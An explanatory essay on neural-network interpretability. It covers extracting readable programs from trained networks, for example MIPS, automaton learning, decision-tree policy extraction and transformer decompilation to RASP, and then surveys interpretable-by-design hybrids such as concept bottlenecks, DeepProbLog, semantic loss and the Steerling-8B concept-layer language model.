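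A complete explanation of a network does seem to need a symbolic description, since people need named parts and rules to follow and test it. Less complete methods can do without one. A probe that outputs a score, or a steering vector that shifts the network's activations, can be useful without anyone writing down a rule. The finished system doesn't have to run a classical algorithm either, because the hospital could keep its network and use H only to audit it. Whether any network of useful size has an H short enough to read is an empirical question, and Belinkov's bag of heuristics is discouraging early evidence.

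## Can a trained network be rewritten as a readable program?

Researchers have rewritten small networks, each trained on a single well-defined task, as readable programs, some only a line or two long. Nobody has done this for a whole language model. The easiest case to follow is parity, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and decides whether the number of 1s is odd.

### From hidden numbers to one line of code

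A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. Its only memory of what it has read is a list of numbers called the hidden state, and after each symbol it computes a new hidden state from the old one. Suppose a network has learned parity with a hidden state of just one number, and it reads the string 1011:

| Symbol read | Hidden state | 1s so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 1 |
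| 0 | 1.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 3 |

If the number stays close to either 0.3 or 1.7 on thousands of other strings too, we can call the first cluster "even" and the second "odd" and ignore the small differences. Running the network from each cluster on each symbol then gives four transitions:

```
even, reads 0  →  even        odd, reads 0  →  odd
even, reads 1  →  odd         odd, reads 1  →  even
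```

This is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. If we write even as 0 and odd as 1, the four transitions match an operation called exclusive or (`^`), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. So the whole network comes down to one line, repeated for every symbol:

```
odd = odd ^ bit
```

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted the same line from a real network, apart from the variable names.

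The program is right for strings of any length, but the network might not be. If small errors pushed the hidden state up by 0.01 with each symbol, a value of 0.3 would reach the midpoint between the clusters after 70 symbols, and the network would start making mistakes that the program doesn't. The program is the better choice for computing parity, but predicting the network requires a program that makes the same mistakes, which is harder to find.

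### MIPS

Michaud's group, which included the physicist Max Tegmark, built a system called MIPS to automate these steps. MIPS first trains its own network, searching over five size settings, such as the length of the hidden state and the width of the layers, for the smallest network that gets every test example right. A hidden state of one number was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks in the experiment, and the most demanding task needed 81 numbers.

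The weights of even a tiny network usually look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. One network might store a and b while another stores a + b and a − b, from which later layers can recover a and b. MIPS therefore changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights, applies the inverse change wherever the network uses that state, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

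This can make a big difference to the final program. One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the tidying, MIPS produced five tangled equations with constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With it, the program passes each new number x down a chain of five variables and adds them up:

```
a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
y = a + b + c + d + e
```

MIPS then tries to express the hidden states as whole numbers. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so each state equals 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 or 5, and MIPS keeps only k. When the states form two, four or eight clusters, it can treat them as bits instead. It tries every assignment of bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

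By this point the network is a lookup table that lists the next state and output for each combination of state and input. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, it writes several correct logical formulas and picks the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and, if that fails, searches combinations of operations such as addition and remainder. It then puts the formulas into a Python loop.

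Binary addition shows the method at its best. The network read two binary numbers one column at a time, and its hidden states formed four tight clusters, or two bits. MIPS produced these lines (the comments are added here):

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d         # the digit to write down
next_b = b + c + d > 1     # the carry
```

Here c and d are the digits in the current column and b is the carry from the previous one. This is the ripple-carry adder that engineers build into hardware, and MIPS found it without learning from any human-written code. The researchers also translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that the program, though not the network, adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly, to ten bits.

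MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each rule from example lists, solved 30 and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison dates from January 2024 and is outdated because language models are now much better at writing code. It also had little to do with interpretability, since GPT-4 Turbo never saw the networks.

MIPS succeeded on 32 tasks and failed on 30. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so all 30 failures are failures to extract a program from the network. Some of the failed tasks are surprisingly similar to ones that MIPS solved. It extracted the parity of the last three bits but not the last four, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4. The researchers found two common causes. Noise can put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, which is enough to prevent MIPS from finding a simple formula. Other networks,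 such as those that find the most frequent digit, store information in continuous values that don't form clusters.

Even some of the correct programs are hard to read, and a reader would need a while to notice how simple their tasks are. One program keeps a running total by starting at 884, subtracting each number as it arrives, and then subtracting the result from 884. For the AND of two bits, which a programmer would write as `c and d`, MIPS produced a formula with six clauses and two extra variables.

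### Learning an automaton by asking questions

MIPS needs a tiny network that it has trained itself. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with a recurrent network that someone has already trained to accept or reject strings. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a "teacher":

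- Does this string belong to the language?
- Is this automaton correct, and if not, which string does it get wrong?

For parity, the teacher rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so reading a 1 must lead to a second state. From that state, reading a 0 gives 10, which the teacher accepts, and reading a 1 gives 11, which it rejects. These five answers are enough for L* to draw the two-state automaton.

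The trained network can serve as the teacher for questions about single strings. Questions about a whole automaton are much harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare, and Weiss and colleagues call the exact problem "likely to be intractable". Their approximation divides the network's hidden states into regions and builds a second automaton with one state per region. When the two automata classify a string differently, the program runs the string through the network to find out which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the program splits one of them. The process stops when the automata agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't prove that either automaton matches the network.

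The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages (one is "no three 0s in a row"), in under two seconds each. Its counterexamples may be more useful in practice. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds.

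But the method never found a good automaton for that network. The last one it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. A hospital could use the same search to look for malformed records that a network wrongly accepts, even if the search never produced a readable description of the network.

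### Decision trees that copy a policy

Automata suit networks that read strings, but a decision tree is a more natural target for a network that picks actions based on a handful of measurements. A tree trained only on a record of the network's choices will make some mistakes, and these lead to situations missing from the training data because the network never got into them. An older method called DAgger lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation that comes up, and trains the tree again.

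VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, also takes account of how much each mistake costs. It weights a situation by

weight = value of the network's choice − value of the worst action

where the value of an action is the future reward the network expects after it. Suppose the network is playing Pong and the ball is far away. The best move might be worth 20 points and the worst 19.9, for a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 20 and 18, for a weight of 2. VIPER then samples the second situation twenty times as often, and the tree spends its branches where they matter.

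On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. However, the network played from the screen image. For the tree, someone had already turned the image into symbols, in this case seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed.

Whether a person can read a tree with 769 nodes depends on what they want to know. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind one action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so anyone could check a single move, though I doubt many people would understand the strategy. Smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between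 size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues were more interested in proving a program correct than in reading it. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in every test game. They wrote the tree and the physics of the game as constraints and had a solver look for a starting position from which the paddle would miss. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, ran the solver again, and proved that the tree now never loses, provided the ball follows the assumed physics and keeps a minimum vertical speed.

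The original network didn't have that fault, so the tree was a misleading description of it. But the repaired tree was arguably better to use than the network, because nobody could show that the network had no faults. The proof is useful only to people who run the tree instead of the network.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

When a network computes continuous quantities, researchers can use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. MIPS applies the same method to whole numbers. The search gets much harder as the number of variables grows, so it helps to break the network into parts first.

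In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues turned parts of trained networks into formulas. They trained the networks on physical systems, using one small part of each network to compute the interaction between each pair of objects, and pushed that part to pass on as few numbers as possible. By fitting formulas to that part, they recovered known force laws. They also found a new formula from a dark matter simulation, which uses the mass of nearby structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is. The formula predicted this better than the network itself on data unlike the training data.

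These results are close to ideal for a physicist, but the last one is less welcome to an auditor. It means the formula and the network give different outputs on unfamiliar cases, which an audit most needs to cover.

### Decompiling transformers

Modern language models are transformers. They handle many positions in a text at once, so they have no single running state to sort into clusters. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them transform the information at each position separately. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language built around the same steps. A RASP program starts with the tokens and their positions and has three main operations:

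- *select* decides which other positions each position reads from
- *aggregate* combines what it finds there
- *elementwise* operations compute something at each position on its own

A program can find the most frequent letter in "abca" by aggregating over all positions with equal weight. This gives 0.5 for a and 0.25 each for b and c, and the program outputs the letter with the largest share.

A tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from trained weights is harder. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a compiled transformer contains only the parts its program needs, while ordinary training doesn't produce such minimal networks. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Daniel Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen avoided this problem by restricting the weights during training to those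 that correspond to a valid program. Each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each attention step follows a yes-or-no rule. The finished network converts directly into code, but the method can't be used on an assistant the hospital already has.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained in the ordinary way. It first translates the whole network into a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if the operation that rescales the activations at each layer can be replaced by a fixed linear one. However, the program grows rapidly with depth. A network with one layer of four attention heads becomes 56 lines of code, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines.

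They then prune with an optimiser, which removes inputs and operations as long as the outputs barely change. A further step replaces learned matrices with entries from a small library, such as "equal to" or "one position earlier". For the task of finding the most frequent letter, pruning reduced both of those translations to equivalent three-line programs.

The extracted program for copying a list that has no repeated items is also easy to follow. To copy 7 3 9, it first labels each item with the one before it, so 3 gets the label 7 and 9 gets the label 3. After writing 7, it finds the item labelled 7, which is 3, and writes it. The decompiler automatically produced the same mechanism that interpretability researchers had already found in language models and named an induction head.

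The experiments used small GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Network worked on longer inputs | Network failed on longer inputs |
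|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

This fits an existing conjecture that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve its task. If the conjecture is right, extraction works best on networks that have learned a real rule, and a failed extraction is a hint that the network relies on something messier.

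I wouldn't rely much on that hint. Huang and colleagues treat failures on the networks that didn't generalise as a finding about those networks, but they admit that the method can miss a short program that exists. It succeeded on brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed at 3, where the network didn't tolerate the linear replacement. Depth 3 seems unlikely to need a fundamentally different algorithm. The success rates also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the network that generalised best for each task, and a program can pass with up to one input in ten unexplained.

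Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data are too varied. They think the model may contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence for that. Nobody has yet tested their method on a full language model.

### Testing a program by swapping internal states

A program and a network can produce the same outputs in different ways. The "urgency" test described earlier, which comes from the theory of causal abstraction, therefore also checks the steps in between. Researchers run both on one input, the base, but replace the program's variable and the network's matching activations with the values they take on a second input, the source. The score is the percentage of these input pairs on which the program and the network give the same output.

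In the program for the binary adder, part of the hidden state holds the carry. To test this, we use a base run that adds 1 + 0 in the first column, leaving a digit of 1 and no carry, and a source run that adds 1 + 1, leaving a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. We copy only the carry part of the hidden state from the source to the base, then give the network 0 + 0 in the next column. It should now output 1 instead of the 0 it should output without the copy. If it still outputs 0, the program has put the carry in the wrong place, no matter how many sums the program gets right.

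The test is informative only when researchers change one supposed variable in the hidden state and leave the others alone. We would have learned almost nothing from copying the entire state. A recurrent network carries information about its past only in that state, so replacing all of it is the same as giving the network a different first column.

Someone also has to propose the program. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some methods can only find a circuit (the part of a network that does a given job) for an algorithm that researchers specify in advance, and that different analyses of the same behaviour can yield different circuits. A high score therefore supports a program without showing that it is the only good one.

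### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic should be a favourable case for extraction, because a short program for it is well known. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in four language models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, is the source of the "bag of heuristics" that Belinkov described. They used a simpler kind of swap, in which they replaced one component's output while a model processed "226 − 68 =" with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose.

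Most of the computation took place in the middle and late layers of the model. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons respond to patterns that people can recognise. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

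No single neuron computes the answer. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, while numbers such as 148, 155 and 168 get two, so the model outputs 158 without any rule subtracting points.

To test whether the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules kept many answers correct. In a second experiment, on the model Pythia, they switched off 25 relevant neurons per layer, and accuracy dropped almost to zero.

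This interpretability work succeeded, but its result is discouraging for anyone hoping for a readable program. We could write the mechanism down as thousands of weighted rules for each operation, which might be fairly faithful but would be far longer than the ordinary rule for subtraction. The program would also be hard to repair, because the model's errors usually didn't come from a missing rule. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it solved, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly too little support.

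Other researchers have found tidy algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition, so messy arithmetic isn't inevitable. The four models in the study receive numbers up to some limit as single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama 3), without the separate digits that people use to carry and borrow. A model given one digit at a time might have learned something closer to the school method. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how today's much stronger models do arithmetic.

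### The cost of finding the right circuit

Even when a network contains a short program, finding it can take too long. Suppose a network has 100 components and we want the smallest set that reproduces some behaviour. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Having many candidates to check doesn't prove the problem is hard, because an algorithm might be able to skip most of them. But in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple feedforward networks. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. For many versions, even finding an approximate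 answer is intractable. Some more modest questions are tractable, so researchers can sometimes make progress by asking those instead.

These results are about the worst case, and the networks people train may be much easier. CORELS, the rule-list program described earlier, handles a similarly rapid growth in the number of candidates. Huang and colleagues pruned a program from 16 million lines to three by following gradients and unfolding the program in stages, without checking every subset. Shortcuts like this aren't guaranteed to work. Researchers can directly test any short program they find this way, but if they find none, they can't tell whether the network has none or the search missed it.

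## Can a network be built to reason through symbols people can read and correct?

Engineers can choose the readable steps first and train the network to use them, which avoids the search for a hidden program. In a concept bottleneck model, the readable step is a short list of named quantities. In DeepProbLog, it is a logic program that takes a network's predictions as input. Semantic loss applies a rule only during training, so the finished network has no readable step.

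### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. An ordinary network goes straight from the pixels to a grade. Theirs first estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and computes the grade from those ten numbers alone:

pixels x → concepts c = g(x) → grade y = f(c)

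To build such a model, engineers resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept. They then add a term to the loss that compares each unit with a human label. Every training x-ray therefore needs ten concept labels as well as a grade, though the finished model works from the x-ray alone. The combined loss is

task error + λ × sum of the concept errors

Suppose that on one x-ray the task error is 0.25 and the concept errors add up to 0.60. With λ = 1 the loss is 0.85, and most of it comes from the concept errors. With λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.256, so the concept labels may have almost no effect on training.

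Koh and colleagues called this joint training and compared it with two ways of training the halves separately. In the sequential version, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes. In the independent version, f learns from the human concept labels and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct the bone-spur value and f recomputes the grade. She can also set the joint space to normal to see whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis. This tests only the model's behaviour and doesn't show what would happen in a real knee, because a concept can help predict a disease without causing it.

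The researchers also tested the design on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays: root mean square error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

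The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. On the x-rays, the sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. But knee x-rays are a favourable case, because radiologists use these same features when they assign the grade, and few of the hospital's decisions have a ready list of features like this.

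Training on the concepts made them easier to read from the network. Linear probes for the same concepts in the ordinary network had an average error of 0.68 on the x-rays, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. On the birds, the error was 9% for the probes and 3% for the bottleneck. The bottleneck also made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, and the ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

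### What a correction is worth

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's help by replacing the model's concept values with the human labels in the data set. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, the model needed corrections to several groups of concepts before its accuracy rose much, partly because the program picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird being identified.

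The training method strongly affected how much corrections helped. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate on the x-rays, although it was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections. Its second half, f, had learned from human labels, which are what a correction supplies. In the other versions, f had learned from g's predictions instead of the correct values. In a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. A user who saw only a number labelled "bone spur" could not tell which kind of model she was correcting.

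The simulated expert also never made a mistake, so Koh's figures measure what perfect corrections would achieve. A tired nurse would presumably achieve less. Michel--Délétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, reviewed hybrids from 2021 and 2022 and noted that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. They also cite evidence that people working with an AI can decide faster but less accurately when it gives explanations.

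The hospital's three quantities (urgency, mobility and need for an interpreter) may also leave out something important, which lowers accuracy. Engineers may be able to restore it by letting the message bypass the bottleneck and reach the final step directly. But a nurse who then lowers the urgency may see no change, because the bypass can still carry the words "chest pain". Koh and colleagues acknowledged that such a side channel prevents people from cleanly correcting a single concept.

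### Adding digits with a logic program

In the x-ray model, f was a small neural network, so a radiologist could read the ten concepts but not the calculation that followed. Replacing f with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, made corrections less effective, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, had already found a way to make the second half readable, by writing it as a logic program. Their best-known task shows the system two images of handwritten digits and requires the sum. The program needs one rule:

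```
addition(X, Y, Z)  if  digit(X, A) and digit(Y, B) and Z = A + B
```

Here `digit` is a neural predicate, a statement whose probability comes from a network. For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program combines them as follows:

P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b)      over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the network thinks the first image is a 1 (0.8) or a 7 (0.2), and the second a 2 (0.9) or a 7 (0.1). There are four possible pairs:

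| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The system answers 3. If a person sees that the first digit is a 7, they set p₁(7) to 1 and p₁(1) to 0, and the program recalculates, giving 9 a probability of 0.9 and 14 a probability of 0.1. The correction doesn't change the addition rule or the probabilities for the second image.

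Nobody has to label the individual digits for training, because the sums are enough. Suppose the correct sum in the example is 9. The program gave it a probability of 0.18, so the loss is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. P(9) contains the term p₁(7) · p₂(2), so raising p₁(7) by 0.01 raises P(9) by 0.009 and lowers the loss by about 0.05. Raising p₁(1) wouldn't help, since 1 needs an 8 to make 9 and the network has ruled out an 8. The training step therefore shifts the first image's probability from 1 towards 7. For any weight θ in the network, the full calculation is

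dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ)

where L is the loss, P is the probability of the correct sum and the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The logic program supplies dP/dpᵢ, and the ordinary training procedure supplies dpᵢ/dθ. Each side can treat the other as a black box.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this system with an ordinary image network that has to learn the sums directly:

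| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The last figure for DeepProbLog is very unstable, with a reported spread of 25 points either way. The comparison is also rather one-sided, because a programmer gave DeepProbLog the rule for addition, so its network has to distinguish only ten digits, while the ordinary network has to distinguish a hundred combinations. But that advantage is the reason for using a rule, and it carries over to new tasks. With a slightly different program and no further training, the same digit network added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit examples reached 60.9%.

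Programmers can also leave a gap in the program for the network to fill. In one experiment, they wrote a sorting procedure but left out the decision about when to swap two neighbouring numbers. The network learned that decision from short lists, and the system then sorted lists of 64 numbers without errors. In another experiment, networks read short word problems containing three numbers and picked the order of the numbers and the operations, and the program did the arithmetic. The system solved up to 96.5% of the problems correctly. This second system is closer to the hospital's assistant, since a reader can see when the network picked subtraction instead of addition.

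The two main weaknesses of the approach are that the answers can be right even when the digits are wrong, and that the exact calculation takes a lot of computation as the number of symbols grows.

### Training a network through an ordinary solver

The addition rule is easy to train through because P(9) changes smoothly with the network's outputs. The timetable produced by the hospital's solver changes in jumps. Raising a patient's urgency from 3.0 to 3.1 usually leaves the timetable unchanged, so the slope is zero, but at some point a small increase makes two patients swap places. The solver therefore seems to need a smooth replacement before anyone can train a network with it.

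Training the network requires some indication of how its outputs should change. A gradient through the solver is one way to get this, but Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that it is the only way.

A program can instead work backwards from the correct answer to the symbols that would have produced it. Suppose the network had given the second image a slightly different set of probabilities, with 0.8 for a 2, 0.1 for a 7 and 0.1 for an 8. Two pairs now explain a sum of 9:

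- 7 and 2, with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- 1 and 8, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The first pair is twice as likely as the second, so the trainer can teach the network that the first image is a 7 with weight 2/3 and a 1 with weight 1/3. Any program that finds the pairs will work, even if it isn't smooth. A method called EM-NeSy works this way, and with exact probabilities it produces the same training signal as the usual approach. An older method, abductive learning, revises the network's guesses until they agree with the rules and then uses the revised guesses as labels.

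Other methods run the solver several times, changing the urgencies slightly and comparing the resulting timetables. If a higher urgency for patient 17 brings the timetable closer to the one the hospital wanted, training adjusts the network to give that patient a higher urgency. This estimates a slope for training to follow when the solver provides no useful one, but it requires extra solver runs and introduces some inaccuracy. The finished system can still use the original solver, so staff can read and edit its constraints.

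### Rules as a training penalty

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned a logical rule into a number that training can reduce. They treat each output of the network as the probability that a statement is true and calculate the chance that a random draw from those probabilities would satisfy the rule:

semantic loss = −log Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) )

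The sum covers every combination of true and false values that satisfies the rule. Within each combination, i runs over the true statements and j over the false ones.

Suppose the rule is that the assistant must refer a patient to exactly one of three clinics, and the network's outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations obey the rule:

```
only clinic 1:   0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
only clinic 2:   0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
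only clinic 3:   0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024
total                              0.582
```

The semantic loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.54. It falls to zero as any one clinic's output approaches 1 and the others approach 0. This part of the loss doesn't depend on which clinic is correct, so training can include unlabelled examples. When only 100 images of handwritten digits were labelled and many more were not, adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every training image was labelled, it made almost no difference (99.34% and 99.36%), because the network's outputs already satisfied the rule.

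The trainer adds the penalty to the usual loss with a weight w:

total loss = existing loss + w × semantic loss

Once training ends, the system no longer uses either term. A manager who inspects the assistant will find weights but no rule about clinics. If the hospital decides to allow two referrals, it has to retrain the network rather than edit a line. As with any training penalty, the network can still break the rule. For an unusual message, it might output 0.8 for cardiology and 0.6 for neurology, and software that accepts every score above 0.5 would book both.

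Xu and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens on a harder problem. The network was given a grid of 16 points with some connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two of the points. Adding the penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

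That is a tenfold improvement, but three outputs in ten still broke the rule. The researchers deliberately chose a hard rule, a simple network and a small data set, so a better network would probably break it less often. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, the rule remains part of the system, so even when the network misreads a digit, the program correctly adds the digits it receives.

### Bottlenecks in language models

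A bottleneck of ten concepts is enough for a knee, but a language model needs a much broader one because it can write about almost anything. The company Guide Labs has tried to build one. It announced an 8-billion-parameter model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described the model in detail in August.

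People couldn't label a trillion words by hand, so the team automated the job. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from "sports" to the counting of ranked-choice ballots. Each concept has a short name, a one-sentence description and some typical words. The team then trained a second model to recognise the concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

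The concept layer sits between the main body of the network and the last step, which gives every possible token a score. That score is a simple sum:

score of a token = contributions of the concepts + remainder

Suppose the token "cardiology" scores 3.1, with 2.0 from a concept for heart disease, 0.7 from a concept for hospital appointments and 0.4 from a remainder. If someone removes the heart disease concept, the score drops by exactly its contribution, to 1.1. A probe on an ordinary model doesn't guarantee that we can predict the effect of a removal exactly. Even here, the prediction is exact for only one step. If the removal changes the next word, that word becomes part of the model's input, and we can't use the sum to predict the rest of the answer.

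Steerling can also show which words in a request affected its output. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so engineers can mask the word "chest" and measure how the output changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. It can also retrieve training documents that resemble its output, though Madsen and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't show that those documents caused the output.

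On average, Steerling scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This is respectable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. The team's series of smaller models, trained with and without the layer, is a better test. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer made performance slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow. The figures come from the company that built the model, and nobody has tried the design at the size of today's leading models.

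Guide Labs sometimes claims more than its own report supports. The company writes in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". But the formula above has a remainder, and the report requires only that named concepts account for a stated share of a prediction. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) also describes thousands of concepts that the model learned without anyone defining them, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. People could name these afterwards, which is useful, but it is the same kind of after-the-fact interpretation that the bottleneck was supposed to replace.

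### Tests of steering

A user corrects Steerling by strengthening or weakening a concept while the model writes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure in which an auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppresses them. In the company's example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosives, and suppressing the concepts behind them steers it away. The February announcement claimed that controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples.

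*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests steering more systematically, on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each of 100 broad concepts, such as religion, space and war, the researchers steered the model as it continued 30 openings from news stories. Another language model gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it had moved towards the concept and one for fluency. This checks whether steering can change the subject of a text without spoiling the prose, but not whether a user can repair a wrong answer, which is what the nurse wants to do.

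In their medical test, Basu and colleagues tried to correct Steerling's wrong answers by changing its hazard concepts, but this worked no better than changing random ones. They also tried more realistic concept values, taken from the upper end of what the model produced in cases it got right. This corrected 19 of the 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 24 of the 47 it had detected correctly.

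There are good reasons to give this result little weight. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew theirs from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Guide Labs' software page describes the release as a base model, which means it was not trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model in the same test was. Before any steering, Steerling flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell the two apart.

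Chance might even explain the changes. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers from the models' probabilities, and they mention switching to deterministic answers only for some of the Qwen tests. If Steerling flags 36% of the doctor-written hazards more or less by luck, running it again unchanged would "correct" about 30 of the 85 misses and "lose" about 30 of the 47 detections. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. We therefore learn little from the experiment about whether steering would help a bottleneck model that was competent at the task, which outsiders have yet to test.

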